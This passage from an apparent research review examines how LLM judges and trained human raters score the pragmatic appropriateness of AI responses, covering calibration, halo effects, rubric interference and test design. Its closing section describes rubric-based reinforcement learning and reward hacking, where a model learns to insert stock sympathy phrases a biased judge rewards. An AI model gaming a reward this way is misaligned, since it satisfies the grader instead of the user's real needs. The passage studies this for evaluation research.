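Running a judge several times and averaging the scores reduces random variation. Across the twelve judges, scores for the same essay varied from run to run with a standard deviation of about 43 points, and averaging three runs reduces this to about 25. But it doesn't correct Sonnet 4.6's average shortfall of 189 points, because every run is low for the same reason.

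Nine of the judges reached a dependability of .80 after one run, and the other three after two. Dependability here measures only whether a judge would repeat its own scores. Sunkavalli set a harder test on the English essays, comparing the best judge's error with the typical difference between two trained raters. The error was smaller on one of the four essay sets.

The offset accounts for only part of the error. Sonnet 4.6's typical error on the Portuguese essays was 243 points after three runs (the square root of the average squared error). Subtracting its average offset of 189 leaves

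$$\sqrt{243^2 - 189^2} \approx 153$$

points. This remainder comes from essays that the judge rated too high or too low relative to the others, and from errors in the human scores.

To correct a judge's offset through calibration, people score a small set of essays, the judge scores the same ones, and the company adds the average difference to all the judge's later scores. Calibrating with ten of these anchor essays reduced the typical error, averaged over the judges, from 191 points to 167. Using thirty reduced it to 162, and using a hundred reduced it to 160. Stretching or squeezing the scale as well as shifting it reduced the error to 154.

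The effect on pass/fail decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheap judges wrongly failed 56 percent of the essays. After calibration on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10 percent and wrongly passed 16 percent. About a quarter of its decisions were therefore still wrong when measured against the human scores, which are themselves imperfect. Sunkavalli concludes that no judge in the panel was fit to make such decisions alone.

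A single correction also requires a judge to be equally harsh on weak and strong writing. On two of the four English essay sets, judges were harsher on the better essays, which pushed scores toward the middle. Another set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Severity also changed when the same judges gave the Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five separate ones. A company grading appropriateness would probably have to recalibrate each judge for every rubric and community, and after every model update. Checking for shifts after an update takes fairly little work. Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, though the smallest needed about 100.

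### Agreement on the order, but not on the scale

Sachdeva and Boudol found a similar pattern in hate speech labeling, a task closer to pragmatics because it depends on how words affect other people. They had nine models answer ten questions about each of 5,990 social media comments. A scale built from the models' answers ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of .916.

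All nine models had lower severity than the median human rater. A higher score means a more hateful comment, so low severity here, as in the chatbot safety ratings, means that the models flagged content more readily.

All nine models flagged comments about Muslims even more readily than their general severity would predict, and most had a higher threshold for flagging comments about gay people. A judge of appropriateness might likewise be stricter with responses meant for one community than for another, and a single correction for the whole panel's overall severity would miss that difference.

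The models also used some response categories badly. On the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the thresholds between the five answers were out of order, so some of the middle answers didn't mark distinct degrees. Yet agreement on the violence question was high, at .758 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Judges can agree on which comments clearly call for violence and which clearly don't without using the answers in between sensibly. People had trouble with these questions too, and the scale's creators had already reduced each question to two categories. A company should check any middle category separately for its AI judges and its human raters.

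Reversing the order of the ten questions made most of the models less likely to choose the more hateful answers. The effect was statistically significant for the four least capable models. For the most affected, GPT-OSS 120B, a 50 percent chance of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers would fall to about 35 percent. Order might similarly affect a judge that scores strategic adequacy before sociocultural fit. Reversing the questions or putting each in its own prompt would be an easy way to test this.

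### Does the answer key explain the conflict?

Lin's judges were practically interchangeable, while Sunkavalli's differed by a fifth of the scale. The obvious explanation is that most of Lin's questions had official answers and none of Sunkavalli's essays did. If so, AI judges are likely to disagree about appropriateness too, because there are many good ways to tell a customer that her order is lost, and none of them is the official answer.

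The key probably explains only part of the conflict. Six of Lin's questions had at most a reference answer to guide scoring, and the intraclass correlation for them was only .466. But the six judges' highest and lowest scores for the same answer were 8 percent of full marks apart on average, about the same as on questions with detailed rubrics. The correlation was low because the judges gave all the answers similar marks, leaving little variation to agree about. Without a key, they had trouble telling the answers apart, but they didn't differ in severity as much as Sunkavalli's judges did.

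The choice of judges may explain more of the severity differences. Lin's main panel had two recent models at three settings each, while Sunkavalli's included older and cheaper models from four providers. Running Lin's panel on Sunkavalli's essays would show how much the newer models have converged, but nobody has done this. Even if they have converged, they could share the same error, which only a comparison with people would reveal.

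Lin's experiment also never removed the official answer while keeping the criteria, because it removed the criteria first. That missing condition matters most here, since a rubric for appropriateness would have criteria but no official answer. The nearest equivalent is the essays that had detailed criteria but no official answer, which the judges barely distinguished.

Better criteria might help AI judges, but longer criteria don't always help. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open-weight models on three essay collections. Full level descriptions raised the best model's weighted kappa for overall scores from .533 to .601. When the same model scored six separate traits, its kappa was .321 with a prompt that only named the traits and .235 with full descriptions. Newer models may follow long instructions better,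 but a company shouldn't assume that a rubric written for people will suit an AI judge.

Researchers could also write partial keys. For the letter about a deposit, the prompt's writer knows the request is ambiguous, so the key can say that a good response asks which situation applies or covers both. This would help judges score strategic adequacy. For a Romanian family in mourning, people who know Orthodox funerals could note that a good response would probably mention the *parastas*. But the judge might then reward any response that contained the word, including one that pushed a religious service on a family with no interest in it. Keys for sociocultural fit will often need to describe what to consider rather than list required items.

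### Predicting each rater's score

Calibrating an AI judge to the average human rating also fails when the raters have good reasons to disagree. The Lagos and Auckland raters gave the same hospital message a 1 and a 3, and a judge trained to predict the average would give it a 2.

In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) predicted each rater's scores separately, using conversations in which an AI system gave technical help. GPT-3.5, an older model, answered nine questions about each conversation, on matters such as naturalness, conciseness and the user's overall satisfaction, and gave a probability for every possible answer. A small neural network then learned to turn those probabilities into the score that a particular annotator would give. Some of the network's parameters applied to everyone and others to one annotator, so it could learn that one person gives few top scores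 and another cares more about citations.

Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 ratings that 24 annotators gave to synthetic conversations. They then tested it on 223 real conversations, each rated for satisfaction by the person who had taken part. On a scale from 1 to 4, GPT-3.5's own satisfaction score had a typical error of 0.90, worse than the 0.82 from always guessing the average. LLM-Rubric reduced the error to 0.42, or to 0.60 without the settings for individual annotators.

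The reported correlations seem too low for these errors. On the synthetic conversations, LLM-Rubric's error was 0.396, compared with 0.82 for always guessing the average. Predictions that close should correlate with the ratings at about .88 or higher, but the reported correlation is .40. The error and the correlation could both be right if Hashemi and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for each annotator. In that case, much of the improvement would come from learning which annotators tend to give high scores rather than which conversations went well.

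The approach could still be useful for grading appropriateness. A company could train one predictor on ratings from Lagos and another on ratings from Auckland, then report both scores. It would need enough ratings from each place, and the predictors wouldn't show how readers in Manila would judge a response.

### AI judges of pragmatics

The closest test of AI judging against trained raters of pragmatics used human examinees. *AI-based L2 Pragmatic Speaking Assessment* (Youn, 2025) compared scores from ChatGPT-5 and five trained raters for 50 English learners on speaking tasks. ChatGPT's estimates of the learners' ability correlated moderately with the raters'. ChatGPT was more consistent than the raters but spread the learners over a narrower range. It tended to focus on explicit features, such as stock phrases and whether the learner had met the stated conditions of the task, but was inconsistent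 in judging implicit social meaning and answers that strayed from the task.

This weakness could matter a good deal for AI responses. In the study by Sydorenko and colleagues, most of the best performances contained no softening phrase. Chatbots easily produce stock polite phrases, so a judge that rewards these phrases could give high marks to a message that ignores what the reader needs.

A judge trained for the task may do better. *Task-Adapted AI Training for L2 Pragmatics Assessment* (2026) describes a small model that scored spoken requests by American learners of Chinese. It was trained on 489 responses on which all three human raters had agreed, and its scores for the other 751 correlated with the human ratings at .65. Since the raters had apparently disagreed about all 751, this was a harder test than a random sample would have been.

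AI judges do well when they only have to sort responses into clear categories. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined how models refuse requests. On 100 responses, an AI judge agreed with the final human labels on whether the model had complied (kappa = .857). Two people had already agreed perfectly on this, so the decision was easy.

Social qualities that are more a matter of degree are harder for AI judges to rate. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and a panel of AI judges rated the same 300 AI responses. Their average ratings correlated at .60 for how guarded a response was but only .14 for how deferential it was, even though the researchers had chosen responses with a wide spread of scores, which usually raises correlations. The low correlation for deference is discouraging because deference is the quality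 closest to politeness, but people may not have agreed with each other about it either.

A judge may also lack information that the raters had. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) tested a judge that labels politeness strategies. The judge matched 91 percent of the labels on which two researchers agreed, but 70 percent in an outside collection of feedback on performances, where it recognized one of 14 indirect criticisms. The people who labeled that collection knew what each speaker privately thought. "It was interesting" is a criticism if the speaker rated the recital 0 out of 3, but the judge was given only the words. A judge of the hospital's message would similarly need to be told that the patient is 71.

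A model that leaves out the *parastas* may still notice the same omission in another model's response. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, gave models matching tasks in judging and producing language, such as handling questions that rest on a false assumption. Many models were much better at judging whether a response was appropriate than at producing an appropriate one. The tasks had agreed correct answers, though, so the result may not extend to choosing between two plausible condolence letters.

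### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have had AI judges and trained raters independently score the same AI responses for strategic adequacy, discourse coherence and sociocultural fit. *Exploring the potential of AI for pragmatics instruction* provides some of the material for such a study. In it, people scored ChatGPT's apologies, requests and refusals for appropriateness, and gave the apologies significantly lower scores. Several AI judges could score the same responses for very little money.

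A fuller test would use new responses and raters from at least two communities, who would score each trait without seeing anyone else's scores. Each AI judge would score every response under three conditions:

- with the level descriptions alone;
- with the descriptions and a set of scored examples;
- with both of these and a short note for each prompt, in which people from the community explain what a good response should take into account.

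The notes would take the place of Lin's answer key. Researchers should also plant some faults, for example by removing a custom the readers would expect or changing a form of address, to see whether the judges notice. They would calibrate the judges on half the prompts and test them on the other half.

A fair standard for an AI judge would be the performance of one trained rater. For each community, the researchers would correlate each rater's scores with the average of the other raters' scores. They would then correlate each AI judge's scores with those same averages, each of which leaves out one rater. They would also compare severity against these averages, since a judge could rank responses as the raters do and still pass too many. A judge that did as well as a typical rater on both measures could reasonably replace one member of a panel, but it would have to meet the standard again after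 each model update.

If the judges succeeded only with the notes, companies could use them on a fixed set of test prompts, for which local people would write the notes once. The judges would be less useful for checking live conversations, because nobody would have written notes for customers' new requests.

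## Whether raters can score several traits separately

If a rater likes a response's opening sentence and for that reason gives it a 4 for strategic adequacy, discourse coherence and sociocultural fit, the three scores reflect only one judgment. A company that compared two models on such scores would report one finding as if it were three.

High correlations between the traits don't prove that raters failed to score them separately, because a response that is good in one way may also be good in others. For example, once a model has identified that a tenant wants her deposit back, its response can include the right question, put the facts in a useful order and address the landlord properly. Mixing strong and weak models in one sample also raises the correlations, since the strong models tend to do better on every trait.

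Low correlations between trait scores don't prove that raters can separate the traits, because random error also lowers correlations. If two scores measured the same trait, each with a reliability of .60, they would correlate at only about .60. High correlations are also ambiguous. The four qualities in FSI's rubric pilot behaved like a single quality, which could have been due to halo or to a real link between the examinees' abilities, and one set of scores from the same raters can't show which.

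### Measuring each trait in more than one way

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a design that helps with this problem. They treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method of measuring it. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare the correlations. Scores for the same trait should agree across methods. A test can also fail by correlating too highly with tests of other traits.

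In an invented example, trained raters and an AI judge both score the same responses for coherence and fit:

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Raters' coherence and judge's coherence | .60 |
| Raters' fit and judge's fit | .55 |
| Raters' coherence and raters' fit | .45 |
| Judge's coherence and judge's fit | .80 |
| Coherence from one source and fit from the other | .35 |

The raters' two scores correlate less with each other (.45) than with the judge's scores for the same traits (.60 and .55), which suggests that the raters are separating the traits to some extent. The judge's two scores correlate at .80, so a good deal of their overlap comes from the judge. The correlation of .35 is harder to attribute to one rater's general impression, because the two scores come from different sources. Coherence and fit are therefore probably related in the responses themselves, unless the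 raters and the judge share a bias, such as a preference for long answers.

### Which traits separated in language learners

Bachman and Palmer applied this design to language tests in 1981, when they studied the FSI oral interview alongside other tests of speaking and reading. According to the textbook *Communicative Language Testing*, they found that the testing method strongly affected scores, and argued that validation studies should therefore measure several traits by several methods.

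The following year, Bachman and Palmer (1982), in *The Construct Validation of Some Components of Communicative Proficiency*, tested 116 adults who were learning English. They started with three traits, which they called linguistic, pragmatic and sociolinguistic competence, and measured each through an interview, a writing sample, a multiple-choice test and a self-rating. That makes 12 combinations of trait and method. With one score for each, there would be 66 correlations:

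- 18 between scores for the same trait from different methods;
- 12 between scores for different traits from the same method;
- 36 between scores that differ in both.

They then used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify in advance which hidden factors affect which scores and check how well each version reproduces the data. A model of this kind can be written as

$$X_{tm} = a\,G + b\,T_t + c\,M_m + e$$

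Here $X_{tm}$ is an examinee's score for trait $t$ by method $m$. $G$ is general ability, $T_t$ is whatever is specific to the trait, $M_m$ is the effect of the method and $e$ is error. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ can differ from score to score. If one interviewer's general impression raised all of an examinee's interview scores, the increase would count as part of the method effect, because it wouldn't appear in the multiple-choice scores.

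The best-fitting factor model had a general factor and two specific factors, one for sociolinguistic competence and one shared by linguistic and pragmatic competence.

The word "pragmatic" is misleading here because in the 1982 study it covered vocabulary, cohesion and organization, as *Communicative language ability* (Bachman, 1990) explains. Sociolinguistic competence covered register, naturalness and cultural references, which make up most of sociocultural fit. So the trait closest to sociocultural fit separated from the others, while the formal side of discourse coherence did not separate from grammar. None of the three traits corresponded to strategic adequacy. Bachman used this result when he reorganized his model of language ability, which is why the model groups cohesion and organization with grammar and vocabulary.

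But he called the evidence inconclusive. A 1983 study by Allen and colleagues tested grammar, discourse (cohesion and coherence) and sensitivity to register, and its factor analysis did not separate the three. Bachman and Palmer also needed a general factor to explain their results, so even the sociolinguistic scores partly reflected something common to all the tests.

The distinction between grammar and social knowledge may mean less for AI models than for human learners. Some learners pick up polite usage by living among speakers for years, while others learn grammar from books, and these differences help distinguish the two abilities in a sample of people. Current models make few grammatical errors in widely used languages, so their grammar scores would vary little, making it hard to distinguish grammar from social knowledge.

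The 1982 study shows that researchers can distinguish a kind of sociolinguistic ability in learners when they test it in four ways. A rater who gives three scores after reading one response uses only one method and could blend traits that are distinct, so the study doesn't show whether a grader can score them separately.

### Five scales in a Spanish test

A study of a Spanish test at the University of California comes closer to that situation. In *Construct validation of analytic rating scales in a speaking assessment*, Sawaki (2007) analyzed recordings of 214 students accepted to study abroad. Each student imagined visiting a professor, summarized the professor's lecture and related a point in it to their own experience. Two raters independently scored both performances for pronunciation, vocabulary, cohesion, organization and grammar.

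The five scales were highly correlated but distinct enough to support the test's design. Sawaki also used the two tasks, each rated twice, to estimate how dependable the scores were, and found them dependable enough for placing students. Raters could distinguish cohesion and organization from the other scales to some degree, which is encouraging for grading coherence. But none of the scales measured politeness, register or the handling of missing information. The raters were also scoring learners, whose pronunciation and grammar vary in ways that are easy to notice.

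### What a residual correlation measures

Researchers can look for halo more directly by checking whether a rater's residuals from a many-facet Rasch model correlate across traits. The model gives an expected score for each response on each trait, and the residual is the actual score minus the expected one. The residuals will correlate if a rater who scores a response unexpectedly high on one trait usually does the same on the others.

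In an invented example, two equally severe raters, Carla and David, score four responses on a scale of 1 to 5. Each pair of numbers gives the score for strategic adequacy first, then sociocultural fit.

| Response | Expected | Carla's scores | Carla's residuals | David's scores | David's residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0, 3.5 | 5, 4 | +1.0, +0.5 | 5, 4 | +1.0, +0.5 |
| 2 | 3.0, 2.5 | 2, 2 | −1.0, −0.5 | 2, 2 | −1.0, −0.5 |
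| 3 | 3.5, 3.0 | 4, 4 | +0.5, +1.0 | 4, 2 | +0.5, −1.0 |
| 4 | 2.5, 2.0 | 2, 1 | −0.5, −1.0 | 2, 3 | −0.5, +1.0 |

Carla's two sets of scores correlate at .93 and her residuals at .80. When she is more generous than expected on one trait, she is also more generous than expected on the other. David's scores correlate at .52, but his residuals correlate at 0. His scores correlate because response 1 is better than response 2 on both traits, and the model already accounts for that difference. A real analysis would need far more than four responses.

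Even a high residual correlation can have legitimate causes. If Carla is the only rater who knows that a Romanian family would expect a *parastas*, she may reasonably take marks off for both strategic adequacy and fit. Like other Rasch statistics, residuals also don't reveal errors that all the raters share, such as scoring a response too high because they liked its opening sentence.

### Do AI judges show more halo than people?

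The best evidence on AI judges is in Sunkavalli's audit of essay scoring. On the Portuguese essays, the twelve judges scored five criteria in a single call, and their residuals had an average correlation of .264, with individual judges ranging from .15 to .49. The judges' raw scores on the five criteria correlated more strongly, at .48 to .79, but Sunkavalli doesn't count this as evidence of halo, because students who write well tend to do well on several criteria.

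Whether .264 is high depends on the comparison. Sunkavalli had planned to compare it with the residual correlations between trained raters' trait scores on two sets of English essays. Those were between .00 and .07 on one set and .26 on the other. The judges' correlation exceeded the combined human figure of .148 by slightly more than the required .10. But the judges had scored different essays, in another language, on different criteria.

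Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score the traits of the English essays too, and analyzed their scores together with those of the two human raters of each set.

| Essays | Range for AI judges | Median for AI judges | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .07 to .36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .27 to .58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that the judges show more halo than trained people, and treats the question as unresolved. The second comparison wasn't part of the preregistered plan, and he concedes that he might not have run it if the original result had differed.

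The makeup of the panel may explain some of the reversal. The human raters' residual correlations were between .00 and .26 when they were analyzed alone, but between .36 and .59 when the judges were included. With eleven judges and only two human raters, the expected scores mostly reflected the judges' view of each essay. If both human raters liked an essay better than the judges did, their scores would be above expectation on every trait, and the analysis would count that difference of opinion as halo. The table is therefore weak evidence that judges have less halo than people. A fairer analysis might use equal numbers of each, or take the expected scores from a separate panel.

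As a remedy, Sunkavalli also tried having the six cheapest judges score each of the five criteria in a separate call, so that no score could influence the next. The median residual correlation fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved. The test was exploratory. It used 3,750 calls, enough for 125 essays, and didn't include the stronger judges.

The remaining .16 could be a real connection between the criteria, or it could be halo that separate calls don't remove. The judge still reads the whole essay each time, so an elegant opening may raise all five scores. Separate calls can also add separate random errors to the scores, which would lower the residual correlations without making the scores more accurate. A company would therefore want to check whether the separate scores match trained raters' scores for the same traits better than the joint scores do.

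### When one criterion changes the verdict on another

When an LLM judge scores several criteria together, its verdict on one can depend on which others are in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), by researchers at Peking University and Tencent, calls this rubric interference. Unlike halo, which makes a rater's scores more alike, interference can move them in either direction.

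The paper describes four ways to test for it, all of which keep the response the same:

- score a criterion alone, then with the full set;
- score it in a small set, then in a larger one;
- change the order of the criteria;
- add criteria that belong to an unrelated conversation.

On HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with checklists of requirements, the model Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7 percent of the requirements whether it judged each one alone or with the full checklist. All the verdicts on a checklist matched for only 36 percent of the conversations. The second figure is lower mostly because the checklists are long. If each verdict independently had an 88.7 percent chance of matching, all the verdicts on a ten-requirement checklist would match only about 30 percent of the time. Random variation doesn't explain the changes, since repeated runs of the same prompt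 agreed at least 98 percent of the time.

A result from FLASK, a general test of how well models follow instructions, is more relevant to grading appropriateness because its judges score three fixed skills from 1 to 5. Qwen3-32B gave a skill the same score alone as it did alongside the other two 70 percent of the time, and all three scores matched for 41 percent of the responses. Scores can therefore change even when a rubric has only three traits. The 8-billion-parameter version matched on 72 percent of scores, so the larger model was no more consistent here. All the judges in the study were open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may be more consistent.

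The researchers trained the judges to make their joint verdicts match the verdicts they gave on each criterion alone. The share of responses on which all of Qwen3-32B's scores matched rose from 41 to 59 percent on FLASK but stayed at 36 percent on HealthBench. The training requires no human ratings because it treats the separate verdicts as correct. But a judge could therefore learn to repeat its mistakes from separate scoring when it scores the criteria jointly.

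### What a separate score can miss

Scoring each trait separately may not always be better. Suppose a chatbot asks a widow for her late husband's account number in its first reply. Whether this is tactless depends partly on whether the chatbot needs the number to stop a payment due that afternoon. A rater who considers only sociocultural fit may mark the question down without thinking about the task. Coherence also depends on purpose, since a good order for an apology may be a bad order for emergency instructions.

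A rater with only one criterion has only one place to record a fault. An AI judge asked only about strategic adequacy might therefore lower that score because of a rude greeting. If the judge stopped doing this once sociocultural fit was added to the prompt, the change would count as an inconsistency in the study of rubric interference, but the strategic adequacy score given with both criteria in the prompt would be the better one.

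Joint scoring is also cheaper, and it lets the judge write one explanation that connects the criteria. As a compromise, the company could give the judge the full conversation and the definitions of all three traits but ask for only one score per call. The definitions would show which faults belong under the other traits, and the judge would not have just scored those traits. But the extra definitions could themselves cause interference, so the company would have to compare this arrangement with the others.

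The nearest equivalent of separate calls for human raters is to have different people score different traits. One person could instead score all the responses for coherence, then for fit on another day, but might remember their first impressions. Either plan costs more because raters have to be paid for the extra reading.

### Editing one trait at a time

Correlations leave the cause uncertain because nobody controls how good each response is on each trait. Researchers could control it by editing responses. Suppose the hospital's chatbot had sent Folake Adeyemi, the patient of 71, this reply: "Good morning, Mrs. Adeyemi. I'm sorry the clinic has canceled twice. There is an appointment on Thursday at 10. Shall I book it?" The researchers would write three worse versions:

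- For strategic adequacy, the reply offers a leaflet about hearing loss instead of an appointment.
- For discourse coherence, it asks "Shall I book it?" before mentioning any appointment.
- For sociocultural fit, it begins "Hi Folake! Ugh, twice!" and keeps the rest.

The researchers would do this for perhaps 50 responses on different subjects. People from the community who aren't raters would compare each pair and say what had changed, and the researchers would drop any pair in which these people noticed a change in more than one trait. Some edits, such as removing the condolences from a letter about an unpaid bill, will fail this check. The researchers would also include harmless changes, such as "10 on Thursday" for "Thursday at 10", to see how much scores move when nothing important has changed.

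No human rater should see both versions of a response, because the comparison would give the edit away. An AI judge can score both in fresh calls. The researchers would then calculate the average change in each score. These results are invented:

| Trait made worse | Change in strategic adequacy | Change in coherence | Change in fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic adequacy | −1.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Discourse coherence | −0.3 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
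| Sociocultural fit | −0.9 | −0.7 | −1.2 |

If the raters separated the traits perfectly, only the numbers on the diagonal would differ from zero. Here they separate them well when the offer is useless or the order is muddled, but a rude greeting lowers every score. The greeting doesn't make it harder for the patient to book the appointment, so most of the −0.9 for strategic adequacy is probably a halo effect from the rudeness. With 50 pairs, and changes that vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of one point, each average would be accurate to within about 0.3, so chance could explain the −0.2s but not the −0.9.

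An AI judge should take the test under four conditions: with all three traits in one call, with the traits in reverse order, with each trait alone, and with each trait alone but all three definitions in the prompt. If scoring a trait alone reduces the unwanted changes without changing the diagonal, separate calls are better. If the diagonal also shrinks, the judge is missing faults it detected when it scored the traits together, and it probably needed the context.

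Planted faults are usually more obvious than natural ones, so a good result would show only that the raters can separate the traits in fairly clear cases. A bad result would be more decisive, because raters who let a rude greeting affect the coherence score are unlikely to separate the traits when the faults are subtler.

### A profile or a single score

Sawaki says that before a test reports several scores, its scales should be related but distinct, the scores should be reliable, and any overall score should weight the scales by their importance for the test's purpose.

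A profile needs more reliability than it seems to, because its readers look at the differences between scores. If two scores vary equally, have the same reliability $R$, correlate at $r$ and have unrelated errors, the reliability of the difference between them is

$$\frac{R-r}{1-r}$$

If two scores each have a reliability of .80 and correlate at .30, the reliability of the difference between them is .50/.70, or about .71. If they correlate at .70, it falls to .10/.30, or about .33. The difference between two reliable scores can therefore be mostly random error, so telling a developer that a response is "stronger on coherence than on fit" would usually be a mistake. A profile of a whole model is easier to justify, because averaging over a few hundred prompts removes much of the random error. But averaging doesn't remove halo, so the raters or judges still have to pass the editing test.

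A profile is worth the trouble when somebody will act on the separate scores. A developer would fix poor handling of missing information differently from an overfamiliar tone. Separate scores also matter when strength in one trait can't make up for weakness in another. For this reason, advisers using the Spanish test placed students mainly by the lowest of their five scores. A hospital might also reject a chatbot that insults older patients, even if its messages are clear. But the hospital should allow for error, because the lowest of several imperfect scores tends to be too low. If a response deserves a 4 on all three traits and each score has a random error of half a point, the lowest will average about 3.6.

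If the trait scores change together in the editing test, or the company only wants to know which of two models people prefer, it is more honest to report a single score. Raters can still score the traits separately first, since this focuses their attention on specific qualities and may make the overall score more accurate.

A single score can depend mostly on one trait without showing it. Sawaki cites a 1990 study by the language tester Tim McNamara, in which the grammar scale accounted for 68 to 70 percent of the variation in overall ratings on an English test for health professionals. Averaging the traits doesn't guarantee equal influence either, because a trait on which all the models score the same can't affect their ranking. If strategic adequacy, coherence and fit had standard deviations of 0.8, 0.2 and 1.0 and were uncorrelated, strategic adequacy would account for 38 percent of the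 variation in an equally weighted average, coherence for 2 percent and fit for 60 percent. A company that advertised this average as a balanced measure of all three traits would be ranking models almost entirely on strategic adequacy and fit.

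## Authenticity, impact and cost in grading AI responses

Raters could agree closely and distinguish between the traits even on prompts that no user would send. Bachman and Palmer's framework covers this problem under authenticity. Three of its other qualities, interactiveness, impact and practicality, also concern more than the accuracy of a score.

### Isolated prompts and real conversations

Baluta sent her prompts through an API, the connection programmers use, and ended each conversation after one response. Many real conversations are just as short. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had shared publicly from five chatbots. These conversations averaged 4.6 exchanges, with a median of 2. In WildChat, a collection from people who got free chatbot access in return for sharing their logs, the average was 1.6 and the median was 1.

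But most of the exchanges are in the longer conversations. ShareChat conversations have a median of 2 exchanges and an average of 4.6, so the shorter half can contain at most 22 percent of all exchanges. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) covers only English conversations in which the user replied at least once. In those conversations, users replied to an average of 6.9 answers per conversation in ShareChat and 3.3 in WildChat. People probably share their more interesting conversations, so the true average may be closer to the WildChat figure.

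Conversation length also depends on the topic. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), conversations about relationships and personal reflection averaged 2.96 turns, among the longest of any topic. Tact matters a good deal in these conversations, and a single prompt represents them badly.

The last message of a long conversation can't represent the whole conversation. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, used keyword rules to find elements such as budgets, corrections and comparisons in 670 commercial conversations. In 50.3 percent of them, the final message left out an element the user had mentioned earlier. The figure was 72.2 percent for conversations with at least five user messages. Tannenbaum works for an AI-search company, but he found similar results in a public collection of 7,463 conversations.

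Whether a tester reaches the model through an API or a chatbot interface can also affect its scores. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared the two and reached the conclusion in its title. A company that plans to put a chatbot on its website should therefore test that chatbot, with its standing instructions and memory, and not just the model behind it.

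### One prompt, redesigned

Baluta's ambiguous prompt, in which the user asks what to do because "they" have suggested staying away, gives raters too little to judge an answer by. A redesigned version would start with a brief:

| Element | Brief for the redesigned prompt |
|---|---|
| Speaker | A Romanian woman of 45, writing for herself and her husband |
| Relationship | "They" are her cousins, who quarreled with her over the sale of a house. She is still close to their mother. |
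| Purpose | To decide whether to attend her uncle's *parastas* on Saturday, and to send his widow a message that won't worsen the quarrel |
| Community | An Orthodox family in a small Romanian town |

The user shouldn't recite all this. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) found that users in real customer-service chats wrote a median of 19 words, while AI-simulated users wrote a median of 111. The woman might therefore begin, in Romanian, "My uncle's *parastas* is on Saturday and my cousins said it would be better if we didn't come. What should we do?"

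This leaves out the quarrel and the widow's wishes. A person playing the user supplies them if the model asks, and otherwise mentions them in the second message. She then asks for help with the message to the widow. Every conversation eventually covers the same facts. Raters who have the brief can see whether the model asked a useful question, or how well it recovered from a wrong guess. They are also less able to excuse a wrong guess as a national preference for directness, because they know what this family needs.

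Responses to the redesigned prompt provide less evidence about other situations, so a company would need many briefs. It should also keep some prompts as vague as the original, because users send vague messages.

### Does interactiveness apply to a model?

Interactiveness concerns the knowledge, strategies and feelings that an examinee brings to a task, and only some of these have a counterpart in a model. Knowledge does, since a model may or may not know what a *parastas* is, and a task may or may not require it to. Strategies have a partial counterpart, because raters can observe a model asking, checking and revising. They can't observe it setting goals, even by reading its reasoning, because exported reasoning text doesn't reveal the model's internal computation, as Biswas and Lin note. Feelings have no established counterpart. An exam question about divorce may upset a student enough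 to spoil her essay, but nobody has shown that a model has feelings that could interfere like this. Emotional wording can change a model's output, but testers can study that as they would any other change of wording.

One could argue for dropping authenticity. When people are tested, it helps testers choose tasks that engage examinees and let them show what they can do. Someone who scores only responses has no examinee to engage, and construct validity already covers whether a task calls for the right knowledge and skills.

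The alternative is to redefine interactiveness as how far the model's replies can change what happens next. *One Battle After Another* (2025) points out that tests with fixed scripts miss this. Even a multi-turn test can miss the relevant behavior. According to *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), the CURATe benchmark checks whether a model uses personal details from earlier turns, but it doesn't score clarification, repair and other ways of establishing shared understanding.

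The new definition of interactiveness describes something testers should want, but the name fits it poorly. In Bachman and Palmer's sense, an essay written alone can be highly interactive, while the new sense covers only conversations. It seems clearer to drop interactiveness for models and treat responsive conversation as part of authenticity.

### When the rubric becomes the reward

A test for people influences teaching. If an oral exam rewards polite phrases, teachers will drill them. A rubric for AI responses can have a more direct influence, because developers can use its scores to train the model. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how rubrics that began as evaluation tools became training signals.

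In a common version of this training, the model writes several responses to one prompt, and an AI judge decides which criteria each response meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. Software then compares each reward with the group's average and adjusts the model so that the better responses become more likely.

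Suppose a hospital's rubric has two equally weighted criteria, offering an appointment and expressing sympathy. Of four replies, one meets both criteria, two meet one and the last meets neither. Their rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.35. The first reply is 1.4 standard deviations above average and the last is 1.4 below, so training makes replies like the first more likely and replies like the last less likely. If the judge accepts "I'm so sorry to hear that" as sympathy in any context, the model may learn to say it even to someone asking where to park.

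*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Over thousands of adjustments the noise largely cancels out, but the bias pushes the model in the same direction every time.

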